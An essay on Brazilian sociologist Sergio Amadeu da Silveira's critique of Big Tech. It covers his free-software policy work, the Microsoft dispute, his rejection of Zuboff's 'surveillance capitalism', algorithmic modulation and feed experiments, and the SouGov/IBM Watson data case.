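# Sergio Amadeu da Silveira's critique of Big Tech power and surveillance capitalism

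## Who is Sergio Amadeu da Silveira, and what is his complaint against Big Tech?

Sergio Amadeu da Silveira is a Brazilian sociologist who teaches at the Federal University of ABC (UFABC), a public university in Greater São Paulo. He is a veteran of Brazil's free software movement, and in the early 2000s he led the federal government's attempt to replace Microsoft's programs with software that anyone may inspect and change. His later work is mainly about Big Tech, the few very large, mostly US companies that run the main platforms, cloud services and AI systems.

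Silveira argues that Big Tech companies owe their power to their combined control of data about what people do, the algorithms that process those data, and the data centres and networks on which both depend. A company with many users collects more data, the data improve its services, and better services attract customers who then find it hard to leave. Sellers come to depend on the company to reach buyers. Its algorithms steer public debate by selecting what people read and watch, which Silveira calls modulation. Governments that keep their records on the company's machines lose some control over those records.

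### From telecentres to the federal government

Silveira studied who controls the internet before he began criticizing particular companies. He earned a degree in social sciences in 1989, a master's in 2000 and a doctorate in political science at the University of São Paulo in 2005, according to UFABC's staff page *Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira*. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 9*, a 2026 interview, he recalled that his master's research dealt with internet control and regulation.

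Silveira coordinated São Paulo's telecentres, public computer rooms that ran entirely on free software. Free Technology Academy's *Free Software in the Brazilian Government* calls the programme successful. By Silveira's own count, the network had 400 units in the city's poor outskirts.

Free software lets users study, change and pass on its source code, the instructions that programmers write (Birkinbine, 2016, *Free Software as Public Service in Brazil*). The best-known example is Linux, an operating system that volunteers and companies develop together. Brazil was attracted to free software partly because it could save money. Birkinbine cites reports that the country spent nearly $1 billion on Microsoft licences between 1999 and 2004, and an estimate that switching would save about $120 million a year.

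Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president in January 2003 and that year set up a technical committee to bring free software into the federal administration. Silveira was its first coordinator and also became president of the National Institute of Information Technology (ITI), which answered to the Casa Civil, the president's chief-of-staff office (Silveira 2011, biographical note). *Software Livre*, a case study of Brazil's policy (Lerner and Herman 2005), quotes him in that role urging governments to use their "tremendous buying power" to speed up the spread of free software, so that the country would gain technological independence as well as save money. He still makes this argument about public purchasing, now against cloud companies.

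### The dispute with Microsoft and the missing decree

In March 2004 the magazine *Carta Capital* quoted Silveira comparing Microsoft's business practices to those of a drug dealer. According to *Microsoft*, Cadina's article for *Linux Journal*, he was referring to the company's offer of Windows to state and city governments for social inclusion programmes. In this comparison the gift was a first dose, because people who learned to use a computer on Windows would need Windows afterwards.

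In June, Microsoft's Brazilian subsidiary filed a "Demand for Explanation" in court, a step short of the lawsuit some reports called it. According to IT World Canada, the filing asked the court to make Silveira publish a retraction at his own expense. He refused, telling a conference that the government's work on open software "does not require explanations to monopolies". Microsoft said it was "not suing anyone". ITI's lawyers pointed out that the three-month period for a defamation suit had expired on June 17.

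The specialist site LWN, in *A legal attack in Brazil* (2004), judged the drug-dealer remark and Microsoft's reaction equally over the top. It also quoted Bill Gates saying in 1998 that people who copied Microsoft's software without paying would "get sort of addicted", and that the company would later work out how to collect. Silveira was still making a calmer version of the point seventeen years later in *Inteligência artificial baseada em dados e as operações do capital* (2021), an article on how AI serves capital. He argues that unlicensed home copies never hurt Microsoft's profits, because they gave employers a mass of trained Windows users at no cost.

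The migration was slow. Silveira wanted to convert 300,000 federal computers, and in mid-2004 he said that between 4,000 and 5,000, under 2 per cent, had been converted. He hoped to reach half within three years.

A presidential decree might have sped up the move to open source. Silveira pressed for one, and told the Institute of Network Cultures that it failed because it displeased part of the government, including the ministers Antonio Palocci (finance) and Luiz Fernando Furlan (trade and industry). This is his own account, but there is outside evidence that a draft existed. *Government Open Source Policies*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports in its June 2005 entry that Lula was "studying a draft decree" to make open source compulsory in federal departments.

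Weaker rules took its place. Birkinbine describes the government's 2004 resolutions as not particularly binding, and a 2010 instruction as the firmest measure Brazil adopted. That instruction required officials to consider free software first and to justify any purchase of proprietary software before they could get a budget for it. *A Efetividade das Iniciativas do Governo Brasileiro para Software Livre*, a later review of the policy, finds that the federal government gradually gave up its support for free software after the Workers' Party lost the presidency in 2016.

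By then Silveira had long since left the government for the university. He stayed involved in public policy through the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), whose members represent government, business, civil society and researchers. He first joined in April 2003 as the Casa Civil's member, under CGI.br's *Portaria Interministerial Nº 740* (2003). CGI.br's minutes of June 2011 list him as a representative of civil society. CGI.br's *Portaria Interministerial Nº 784* (2014) made him a substitute member for the scientific community for three years, and CGI.br's *Portaria Interministerial Nº 3.803* (2017) gave him a full seat for three more, starting on 1 June 2017. UFABC still lists him as a member, but this is out of date, since CGI.br's minutes of August 2020 list other people as the scientific community's representatives.

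### From software licences to platforms and clouds

In 2004, Silveira objected to software licences under which a government paid Microsoft to run programs it could not read or change. Free software removed the licence fee and let the government read and change the code. Silveira no longer thinks this is enough, because the companies he now criticises run on free software.

Android is his first example. Google built it on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel carries a free licence, the General Public License (GPL), and anyone may still download and alter it. Yet Silveira told the Institute of Network Cultures that the most used mobile system in the world "is no longer free", because Google controls it. His point concerns the phones themselves, whose hardware requires particular software. Few people can remove what the manufacturer installed, and substitutes often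 don't work with the telephone operators' networks.

The other example is the cloud, the computing power and storage that customers rent in a company's data centre instead of owning machines. Silveira notes that most of Amazon's cloud and a large part of Microsoft's run on Linux. Customers pay no licence fee for Linux but have no control over the system, because the cloud company houses and administers it. Silveira objects that corporations "transform collective work into private profit".

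Free licences did not stop this because they deliberately permit commercial use by anyone. The GPL requires people who distribute a modified program to share their changes, but a cloud company that runs the program on its own servers is not distributing it, so it does not have to share anything. The licence protects access to the code, but by the 2010s the advantage lay in owning data centres, phones and stores of user data, which no software licence covers. "Capture" is perhaps too one-sided a word, since companies also pay many of the programmers who write Linux, but this does not help a ministry or a university that has moved its records to a rented server.

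In the 2021 article, Silveira describes a devastating attack by capital on free software communities around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. He says companies co-opted developers, took collectively written code into private hands and turned the "free" model into an "open" one, which still shared code but abandoned the politics. He gives no names or figures for the co-opted developers, so this part is better read as a participant's testimony than as a finding. The change in Microsoft is easier to check. The company once relied on selling licences, but it bought the professional network LinkedIn for $26.2 billion in 2016, agreed in 2021 to buy the health-care AI company Nuance for $19.7 billion, and moved into cloud services, education and farming. Silveira sees the same procedure in all these businesses, where Microsoft obtains data from everyone involved in an activity and then mediates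 between them.

In a newspaper-style polemic, Silveira (2023) responds to Brazilian officials who have told him that free software lost. Their arguments include that Linux succeeded on phones only because of Google and that the cloud is cheaper. He concedes that the cloud is cheaper, but argues that a country which always buys the cheapest service available today never builds an alternative. Free software first took hold in Brazil's universities, but a monitoring project he cites, Educação Vigiada ("Education under Surveillance"), found that more than 72 per cent of the country's higher education institutions had handed the storage of their email to Google and another 8 per cent to Microsoft.

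### Four terms in the argument

Some of Silveira's vocabulary comes from Marx and some from computing, and he uses both in the same paragraph.

Surplus value is Marx's term for the value that workers produce beyond what they are paid, which the owner of capital keeps. If a day's work adds 300 reais of value and the wage is 120, the surplus value is 180. Silveira insists that capitalism still depends on surplus value, though the extraction no longer happens only in factories. For this reason, he does not follow Shoshana Zuboff, the American scholar who named today's system "surveillance capitalism".

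One of his examples outside the factory is Uber. It is a platform, a digital service that connects the two sides of a market, such as drivers and passengers, and collects data from both. Uber can see how many rides its app is producing anywhere at any moment. If a rival appears in one city, the company can offer free rides there, pay drivers more, or cut its own percentage for months. Drivers see only their own trips. They pay the costs of the car and have no employment rights, while Uber takes a high share of each fare. Nick Srnicek, who writes on the digital economy, named an economy led by such firms "platform capitalism."

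Datafication means converting activities and relationships into data that a computer can store and process. A school roll call is a simple example. Silveira told the Institute of Network Cultures that teachers in the state of Paraná must photograph their pupils with an app that recognises faces and records who is present. Roll calls used to leave a list of names, but the app also needs biometric data on children.

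The last term, the machine-learning model, is the most important. Programmers build a model by giving a computer many examples rather than writing the rules by hand. The computer adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Those numbers are the model, and they hold patterns extracted from the examples. They remain in use after the examples are deleted.

Silveira gives the example of SouGov, a Brazilian government app for about a million federal employees and pensioners. Its help chat used Watson, a system from the US company IBM. Under the terms of use, IBM could store what people typed for 30 days so that Watson could learn from it, after which the data would be permanently deleted. Silveira argues that IBM keeps the trained model even if the data is deleted, so the government must continue to rely on IBM or train another system from scratch. He is right about how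 such models work, but the terms he quotes don't make clear whether the chats improved IBM's products in general or only the Brazilian help desk. The value of what the country gave away depends a good deal on which it was.

### "Actually existing artificial intelligence"

Silveira says he studies "actually existing artificial intelligence", a phrase he says he prefers because there is "a lot of mystification" around the subject. It seems to echo "actually existing socialism", a label for the Soviet-bloc states as they were, as opposed to socialism in theory. Silveira similarly wants to discuss the systems that companies build and sell, rather than the machine minds imagined in speculation and advertising.

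In the 2021 article, Silveira describes those systems as a fusion of statistical modelling, heavy computing power and huge amounts of data. If AI consists of these things, questions about it quickly become questions about who has the data and who owns the computers. Even an extremely capable model can depend on data from millions of people and on a data centre that few organisations could afford.

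He also disputes the belief that AI could only have taken this form. He told the Institute of Network Cultures that there is "no single way" to make automated systems, and that public managers who buy whatever works treat technology as if it were neutral. It is harder to show that AI could have developed differently than to show that it depends on data and computing power, which is plain from how the systems are made. He would need examples of alternatives that perform well enough for a ministry to choose them, and he names none in the interview.

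### Main works

The subjects of Silveira's books follow his career. *Exclusão digital* (2001) is about people who lack access to computers and the internet. *Software livre* (2004), subtitled "the struggle for the freedom of knowledge", presents free software as a movement for sharing technological knowledge. He returned to the theme as a co-author of *Software livre, cultura hacker e o ecossistema da colaboração* (Alencar, Machado and colleagues, 2009).

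*Tudo sobre tod@s* ("Everything about Everyone", 2017) turns to privacy and the sale of personal information. *Democracia e os códigos invisíveis* ("Democracy and the Invisible Codes", 2019) covers algorithms and political choice. In 2021 he co-edited *Colonialismo de dados*, on data colonialism, the thesis that appropriating human life as data continues colonial-era extraction. His 2021 article on AI and capital states his economic argument most compactly, and his 2023 polemic applies it to Brazilian policy.

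In November 2025 Silveira spoke at a book launch in São Paulo, at a Homeless Workers' Movement camp that had its own telecentre. The Institute of Network Cultures describes the event but doesn't name the book, which was probably his *As big techs e a guerra total* ("Big Tech and Total War").

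## Why does he reject surveillance capitalism as the name for today's economy?

Silveira accepts most of what Shoshana Zuboff reports about companies such as Google and Facebook. He agrees that they record what people do, use the records to predict what people will do next, and make money from the predictions. But he doesn't agree that surveillance defines today's economy. In his view, companies watch people to accumulate capital, and capital still grows out of surplus value. He prefers the name "data-based digital capitalism".

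He gives Zuboff only a few sentences in his 2021 article on AI and capital. A second article from around the same time explains some of the reasoning, but leaves open the large question of whether people who use these services for free are working for the companies.

### Zuboff's account

Zuboff defines surveillance capitalism as an economic order that takes human experience as free raw material for predicting and shaping behaviour. Zuboff (2019) traces it to Google around 2001 in *What Is Surveillance Capitalism?*. In Google's first years, the company used records of people's searches to improve the search engine. Because the data went towards benefiting the users who supplied it, Google had nothing left over to sell.

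After the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue, and Google began using the records to match advertisements to the people most likely to click on them. Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for data beyond what a company needs to improve its service. Computers turn this surplus into predictions of what people will do, and advertisers buy the predictions. She calls the markets for them "behavioural futures markets" because the buyers are betting on people's behaviour. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

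Better predictions require more data and more varied data, so companies went from collecting data on web searches to collecting it from homes, cars and bodies. Zuboff argues that they eventually found the most reliable way to predict an action is to cause it. One of her examples is the mobile game Pokémon Go, which led players to restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits.

Zuboff's boldest claim is that the means of production are now subordinate to "means of behavioral modification". Lucas (2020), in *Capitalismo de vigilancia*, quotes a passage from her book in which she goes further and argues that the struggle for power in society no longer centres on class and production, but on the hidden, automated engineering of behaviour. A Marxist could accept her earlier claims but would have to reject this one.

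### What Silveira accepts and what he denies

Silveira writes that the processes Zuboff describes are "empirically observable". But he thinks treating surveillance as the essence of capitalism "does not seem to be the most comprehensive" way to characterise it, because capitalism still rests on surplus value, even though the factory is no longer the main place where value arises.

Pointing out that surplus value still exists does not refute Zuboff, who says herself that surveillance capitalism keeps competition, profit-seeking and growth, and adds laws of its own. She and Silveira disagree about what drives the surveillance. Silveira thinks the pursuit of profit explains it, whereas Zuboff thinks the need to predict and shape behaviour has come to govern other business decisions.

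Silveira and Zuboff hold similar views on technology. Zuboff objects to a remark by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that search engines "retain" people's search histories for some time. She replies that a business model, not the nature of search engines, requires this. Silveira (2021), in *Capitalismo digital*, makes the same point about routers, the devices that direct internet traffic. A router sends a phone's unique identifier to a third party only if somebody has written a program that does so.

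Silveira and Zuboff differ more over the idea of raw material. Zuboff compares human experience to virgin wood for Google to cut. Silveira criticises the business world's comparison of data with oil, but his objection applies to her comparison too. He writes that data "don't sprout from the ground". Before social networks, people could hardly know how many friends someone had. The number exists because Facebook built a button that produces it, mainly for marketing, and stretched the meaning of friendship to do so. If people and machines make data, it is reasonable to ask whose labour produced them, and Zuboff's comparison makes that question easy to overlook.

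### From informational to data-based capitalism

Silveira considers several other terms before arriving at his own. The oldest is "informational capitalism", which he associates with Jean Lojkine, Manuel Castells and Carlota Perez. It means that information technologies have become the most valuable products and the most important tools. Industry continues under it, just as farming continued under industrial capitalism.

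"Digital capitalism" comes from a 1999 book by Dan Schiller, who studies the political economy of communications. Schiller emphasises markets and government policy. States privatised telephone companies, and regulators let businesses configure the new networks to suit themselves. Silveira adds the role of finance. In June 1999 Google announced $25 million from venture capital firms, though it sold no products and charged nothing for searches. YouTube received $3.5 million from a venture capital firm in 2005, and Google bought it for $1.65 billion the following year.

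Silveira thinks neoliberalism, the doctrine of free markets and a small state, "very probably" influenced the direction digital technology took. Schiller's history might suggest the stronger claim that neoliberalism gave the technology its present form, but Silveira says that he can show only a correlation and that establishing a cause would need deeper research. He is less careful later in the same article, where he says that neoliberal doctrine leads governments to buy foreign technology and so blocks local invention. He supports this causal claim mainly with the case of SouGov, the Brazilian government app.

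Srnicek's term "platform capitalism", the title of his 2017 book, emphasizes a type of company. Users deal with one another through a platform, which puts it in a privileged position to record what they do. Srnicek argues that such companies rose because capitalism turned to data to keep growing. Silveira uses this analysis freely and doesn't argue against it. He treats platforms as the kind of company best adapted to the present economy, which is a narrower claim than naming the economy after them.

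"Data-based" is a broader term. A digital lock, unlike an iron one, can record when a door opened, for how long, and with whose password or fingerprint. The lock's owner needn't be a platform and may have no interest in advertising. Silveira also quotes a 2018 World Bank finding that even oil, gas and financial companies were becoming data-driven.

Still, "data-based" has a weakness that he doesn't discuss. If surveillance is a technique that capital uses, so is data collection, and one could object that "data-based", like "surveillance", names the whole economy after one part of it. He supports his term with a history of how Google learned to sell access to finely sorted groups of users, which is largely Zuboff's history. His term is broader than hers, since it includes data about crops, machines and deliveries, but it is not obviously more Marxist, because the surplus value is in his explanation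 and not in the name.

### Three other critics of Zuboff

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, reviewed Zuboff's book at length in the magazine *The Baffler* in 2019. *Capitalism's new clothes* offers a simpler theory, according to a Spanish summary by cristobalrn (2021). In this theory, technology companies, like all companies, try to secure long-term profits by outgrowing competitors, pushing their costs on to others and using political influence, and they extract data where it helps. Morozov thinks Zuboff's argument is often circular, because she explains the surveillance by saying that surveillance capitalism requires it.

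Uber supports Morozov's argument. It lost billions of dollars a year, and investors kept funding it because they hoped it would defeat its rivals. It is hard to believe they did so only for the data. Silveira would agree that profit comes first, but he gives data a larger part in Uber's success because it lets the company see demand everywhere and respond to competitors. Morozov's theory also has an advantage over both Zuboff's term and Silveira's. Because it starts from profit, it would need no revision if companies moved from advertising to cloud computing or AI. Silveira's term would still fit after that change better than Zuboff's, but it too would fail if companies found a way to profit that depended little on data.

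In *A vigilância no capitalismo contemporâneo*, Martins (2022), of the Federal University of Ceará in Brazil, praises Zuboff for documenting the companies' power and for refusing to blame technology itself. But she finds that Zuboff claims without proof that behavioural modification dominates production, and pays too little attention to the state. Police forces use facial recognition, and governments spy on journalists and social movements. In Brazil, lethal violence by police, militias and criminal gangs remains an everyday means of control. Martins therefore treats surveillance as part of the wider problem of hegemony, in which a dominant group rules by winning consent as well as by using force.

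She agrees with Silveira that accumulation still organises the system and that wealth flows from poor countries to rich ones. But she also says platforms did not set the pattern of the Brazilian economy, even though about 74 per cent of Brazilians were online in the survey she cites. This counts against Silveira, because a name that fits California's economy may fit Ceará's badly, and "data-based digital capitalism" has this problem almost as much as Zuboff's term does.

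Martins also explains how surveillance serves surplus value, which Silveira's article does not. Employers can use surveillance to control work more closely, which she calls "supervised subsumption" (subsumption is Marx's word for capital taking charge of how people work). Data about customers also let companies sell goods faster and with less guesswork. A manufacturer that sells its stock in one month instead of three can put the same money back into production sooner and so gain more surplus value in a year, without any unpaid labour from its customers.

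In *China, globalização e imperialismo*, Polita (2025) accepts Zuboff's idea of surveillance capitalism as a real and new mechanism for collecting data and influencing behaviour, but rejects the idea that it is a new era. Polita places it within a second wave of globalisation, in which capitalists responded to the 2008 crisis by looking for new profits online. This is close to Silveira's position, and Polita shares his view that companies from the old centre of capitalism extract the global South's data.

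Polita objects mainly to Zuboff's treatment of China. Zuboff presents China's Social Credit System as an attempt to automate the behaviour of a whole population. She relied on a 2015 CNN article by the China scholar Rogier Creemers, although by 2018 Creemers had published research that found no unified system and stressed the disciplining of officials. She gives China five or six pages in a book of almost 700. She mentions that China's central bank halted a private scoring scheme run by Alibaba, but gives it little credit for restraining corporate power, which she wants governments elsewhere to do.

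The criticism of her sources is convincing, but it doesn't show that Chinese surveillance is harmless. Polita concedes that the authorities barred millions of debtors from buying train and air tickets. Silveira doesn't enter this dispute in 2021, but he writes of a "Sino-American vanguard" in AI and lists Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei among the giants Microsoft must compete with. He thus gives China a larger place among the technological powers than Polita gives it among the platforms of the South.

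### Whose surplus value?

The hardest test of Silveira's position is to say who produces the surplus value. Paid employees, such as Google's engineers, are the easy case.

The case of Uber drivers is less clear, because whether Uber's share of the fare contains surplus value depends on the driver's relation to the company. Suppose a passenger pays 40 reais and Uber keeps 10. If the driver is really an employee whom the company calls an entrepreneur, as Silveira maintains, the 10 reais contain surplus value. If the driver really is self-employed, the 10 reais are a fee for using the app.

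The theory is harder to apply to unpaid users. When a teenager posts holiday photographs on Instagram, the platform gets free content. In 2007 the Brazilian researcher Rafael Evangelista called this "surplus value 2.0". Silveira reports the view that such users perform unpaid labour and the view that they don't work at all but companies still extract value from their social life. He doesn't choose between them. Marx measured exploitation by dividing surplus value by wages, which for an unpaid user would mean dividing by zero. Polita gets around this by treating access to email and apps as the user's reward, in place of a wage. Polita calls the result "behavioural surplus value", but the phrase conflates Zuboff's surplus, which is leftover data, with Marx's, which is unpaid work.

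Silveira's account of how data are produced makes the problem harder. He says some data come from living labour, as when a worker records an observation, but most come from "dead labour", Marx's term for past work stored in machines, which here include software and algorithms. In Marx's theory, machines only pass on the value they already have, and new value comes from living workers. If machines produce most data, then data collection should yield little new surplus value, however profitable it is for a particular company.

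Silveira opens his article on AI with *Inhuman Power*, a 2019 book by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff. By his account, the three Marxists see AI as a weapon that capital uses to expropriate more wealth, and they reject the hope that it will bring equality or end capitalism. They fear a capitalism that no longer needs human beings in order to accumulate. Silveira uses the book as a warning, but two paragraphs later he insists that capitalism still rests on surplus value. He doesn't explain how that could be true of a capitalist economy in which machines did all the work.

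### Profit or rent?

Some writers on the left conclude that the big platforms mostly collect rent, meaning income from owning something that others must use. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, says in *The big idea* (2023) that to enter Amazon is to leave capitalism. He calls the new order technofeudalism, and Sanson and Gurgel (2026) quote him as saying that rent has replaced profit as its engine. The French economist Cédric Durand, interviewed by Velásquez (2025), also sees a new and more predatory mode of production. Viladomiu (2025) explains that, on this view, the extraordinary profits of digital companies resemble feudal land rents and have little to do with surplus value.

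Silveira's position is closer to that of Aguilera (2025). In *Tecnofeudalismo o Nueva Fase*, Aguilera replies to Varoufakis that one must ask what kind of capital produces the rent and how it relates to surplus value. Aguilera sees capital extending its command over life, not a return of feudal lords. Advertising shows how rent can exist inside capitalism. A soap company pays Google with money it made by employing people to produce and sell soap. Because Google controls access to the customers, it takes part of the surplus value those workers created, even if Google's users created none.

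This seems the best way to defend Silveira's claim that capitalism still rests on surplus value, but it conflicts with some of his own writing. Data would then help a company take a larger share of existing value, whereas Silveira often writes as if extracting data created value. The revenue figures he gives can't settle the matter, because they don't separate income from making something from income from charging for entry. He notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook had revenues of $899 billion in 2019, equal to almost half of Brazil's gross domestic product. That comparison exaggerates the companies' relative size, because revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers, while gross domestic product leaves such costs out.

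Silveira's later work continues in the direction of the 2021 article. He contributed a text titled "Digital colonialism, imperialism and neoliberal doctrine" to *Colonialismo digital* (Faustino and Lippold, 2023). He had turned to these themes in 2021 after settling on a name for today's economy, and the title doesn't suggest a move towards Zuboff or technofeudalism.

### What Zuboff could answer

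Zuboff has a good reply to this. Surplus value existed in 1870 and in 1970, so it can't explain what changed after 2001. She argues that companies then gained power over how people behave, even people who neither work for them nor buy from them. She contrasts this with Henry Ford, who raised wages to five dollars a day when companies depended on the public as workers and customers. A company that sells predictions to other businesses depends on its users mainly for data, and those users can't bargain over wages or strike as employees can.

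Paying people for their data would not solve the problem she has in mind either. A fair price would make up for unpaid labour, but when an app steers someone towards a particular shop, that person loses some control over their own life, even if the company paid for the data it used.

The strength of this reply depends on how well companies can steer people. Zuboff quotes the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, who says that if the technology moves even five per cent of people, those people have done something they otherwise wouldn't have done. According to cristobalrn, Morozov complains that Zuboff draws her main conclusions from what technology executives say. Executives whose companies sell influence have reason to exaggerate how well it works.

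Silveira can accept much of her reply without adopting her term, because he too thinks that platforms steer conduct, which he calls modulation. But in the 2021 article he doesn't say how modulation produces surplus value. Martins's point about selling goods faster would partly explain how steering shoppers does so, but not how steering voters does.

The choice of name also affects what a government would try to change. Zuboff says that democracies may even outlaw surveillance capitalism, which she describes in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022) as "what happened when US democracy stood down". A ban on selling behavioural predictions would meet much of what she demands, but Silveira would still object because Brazil's ministries and universities would still rent their computing power from the same companies.

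## How, in his account, do data and algorithms become power?

Silveira's account of Big Tech's power begins with a company's position between buyers and sellers, which lets it learn things about each side that the other doesn't know. In his 2021 article on AI and capital, he describes how a platform brings the two sides of a market together, records what both do, and becomes the mediator they have to deal with. It can then steer what sellers offer and what buyers choose, and use its gains to enter another market.

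### The company in the middle

Google's search engine is one of his examples. Google catalogued what people had put online and let anyone search it, so it learned both what was available and what people wanted. It ranks results partly by their relevance to the searcher and partly by the interests of advertisers, who pay to reach people searching for particular words.

Amazon shows how a mediator gains control over sellers. Many firms make a large part of their sales on its site, but the buyer deals with Amazon, and Amazon sets the rules for delivery. A firm that leaves may lose most of those buyers. Amazon also builds warehouses around big cities, which speeds up delivery and draws more buyers away from small and medium-sized shops. Uber has similar power over drivers because it controls their payments and their access to passengers.

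Successful platforms then expand. Google bought YouTube and the advertising company DoubleClick, and Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp. Silveira writes in *Neocolonialismo ou imperialismo de dados?* that WhatsApp is on about 92 per cent of Brazil's mobile phones. He attributes much of this to "zero-rating", an arrangement with telephone operators under which using WhatsApp doesn't count against a customer's data allowance. This makes WhatsApp cheaper than rival apps for someone with a small prepaid allowance. It is a good explanation of WhatsApp's success, but it depends more on an old-fashioned subsidy than on data.

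The weakest part of the account is the idea that the mediator becomes unavoidable. Uber had all the advantages Silveira describes, yet by his figures the Brazilian ride app 99 had more than 300,000 drivers and 14 million users when the Chinese company Didi bought it in 2018. Drivers can keep both apps open. Brazil's largest online marketplace has long been Mercado Livre, an Argentine company, not Amazon. These rivals are also large platforms, so the Brazilian evidence supports his claim that a few companies dominate, but it gives less support to the idea of a single mediator in each market.

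### Modulation

In *A noção de modulação e os sistemas algorítmicos*, Silveira (2019) calls this steering modulation and defines it as a process of controlling which content people see. He contrasts it with manipulation, which works through the message itself. Early theories of propaganda treated a well-made message as a "magic bullet" that could change the opinions of a mass audience. The later theory of agenda-setting held that news coverage decides which topics people think about, though it may not decide their opinions.

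Silveira thinks Facebook and YouTube have considerable influence over opinion, even though they write almost none of the messages on their sites. Suppose two of a user's friends post about a strike, one for it and one against. Facebook can affect what the user thinks of the strike by putting one post at the top of the feed and the other too far down to be seen, even if the company has no view about strikes.

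To guide its users' behaviour or opinions well, a platform has to know them. It identifies a person, builds a profile, keeps tracking what the person does, and then acts on what it has learned. Silveira illustrates the process with a Samsung patent for working out a phone user's mental state. In one of the patent's examples, someone types 23 characters a minute, presses backspace three times while writing a message and shakes the phone ten times. From these and a few other measurements, the software infers with 74 per cent confidence that the person has had a fright.

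He found 5,162 similar patents, with Microsoft, Google, Apple and Facebook among the holders. Platforms keep their algorithms secret, so patents are a sensible place to look. But as he admits, companies also patent things they never use, sometimes just to block a competitor. The patents are evidence of what companies wanted to be able to do, but they don't establish how well any of it works.

The word "modulation" comes from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon by way of Gilles Deleuze, who used it in a short 1990 essay on "societies of control". Deleuze thought that schools, factories and prisons had moulded people by enclosing them and giving them a fixed form, while newer kinds of control adjust to people continually as they move about freely. He cited his collaborator Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where residents open barriers with an electronic card that may stop working on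 a given day or between certain hours. Deleuze thought the computer that tracks everyone's position mattered more than the barriers.

Silveira also draws on the American media theorist Alexander Galloway, whose book *Protocol* (2004) explains how a network with no centre can still be a system of control. Every computer on the internet must follow shared technical rules, called protocols, to connect. Galloway's explanation fits the internet better than it fits Facebook. Silveira points out that a platform, unlike the internet, is centralised by design, and its managers can change the rules whenever they like.

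In the modulation article, Silveira writes mostly about selling. Platforms keep users comfortable and within reach of advertisements, and he says it is no exaggeration to speak of surveillance capitalism, a term he rejected two years later. He applies modulation to politics in his slides on elections, *Internet, democracia e eleições* (Silveira, 2018), which describe an "automated public sphere" that depends on personal data and is vulnerable to modulation. If he is right, changing what a feed shows should change people's political opinions.

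### What happens when researchers change the feed

The early experiments counted against his account. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. These users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes.

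Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, suggest why. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had to switch feeds and others kept theirs, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

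Turning the algorithm on moved opinion to the right. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, about 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20 per cent of those who stayed. The switchers were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of a ranked group of 100 to about 55th place. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

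The accounts people follow seem to explain this. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, and users still see posts from the accounts they follow after the algorithm is turned off. But only 24 per cent of participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

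This is the best evidence for modulation so far, because X changed opinions by selecting posts that other people had written. But it supports only a limited version of the claim. Party loyalty and affective polarisation (the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one) did not change, and Democrats' opinions hardly changed. If the effect lasted because users followed new accounts, its persistence depended partly on their own decisions, whereas Deleuze describes continual adjustment from outside.

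Other researchers have changed polarisation by designing feeds to do so. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder X feeds in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. They raised or lowered posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After ten days of seeing less of this material, people rated the opposing party about 2 points more warmly on a 100-point scale.

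Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for up to six months. One alternative ranked constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between how people rated their own party and the other one by 1.5 points, and reduced a broader index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no significant effect on support for political violence. The browser extension used in the test worked only on desktop computers, so it missed most of what people see on their phones, and changing a whole platform could have a larger effect.

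One result fits poorly with Silveira's assumption that platforms arrange their feeds to hold people's attention. The alternative feeds reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X by about 20 seconds a day, so X's own ranking was apparently not the best available even for holding attention.

Together, the experiments show that a platform can shift some opinions slightly by choosing what people see. They involved only American users and did not test the persuasion described in the patents, which relies on detailed profiles and on reading people's emotions. A small shift among millions of people could matter in a close election, but none of the experiments showed a change in votes.

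### SouGov and Watson

SouGov, the app for Brazil's federal employees, is Silveira's main example of how data turn into dependence. Its help chat ran on SerproBot, a service of the state computing company Serpro that used IBM's Watson. Silveira objects that IBM deleted the conversations after 30 days but kept the model it had trained on them.

Users may have had more say over their data than Silveira suggests. Under the terms of use he quotes, what they type may be sent abroad. Moraes (2024), in an undergraduate thesis at UFABC, quotes another version, which requires the user's consent for the transfer but also extends it to data that identify the person.

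Neither version settles whether the conversations improved Watson for everyone or only for Brazil's help desk. IBM's own rules partly answer this. According to IBM's *Watson Privacy, Compliance, & Security* (2019), the company used training data from Standard plan customers to develop its general models unless they opted out. By default, it did not use Premium customers' data. IBM's *Information security* (2020), the Watson Assistant documentation from six months before the SouGov terms, applies much the same rule to records of conversations. IBM (2022) kept the rule, but the exemption now applied to Enterprise plans.

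On an ordinary plan, with no opt-out, SouGov's conversations would have helped IBM improve a product it sold to others. Silveira's reading is plausible, and the government's statement that the data was stored for Watson's learning would be odd if Serpro had opted out. But a large public customer might well have bought the Premium plan, for which IBM's rules excluded this use.

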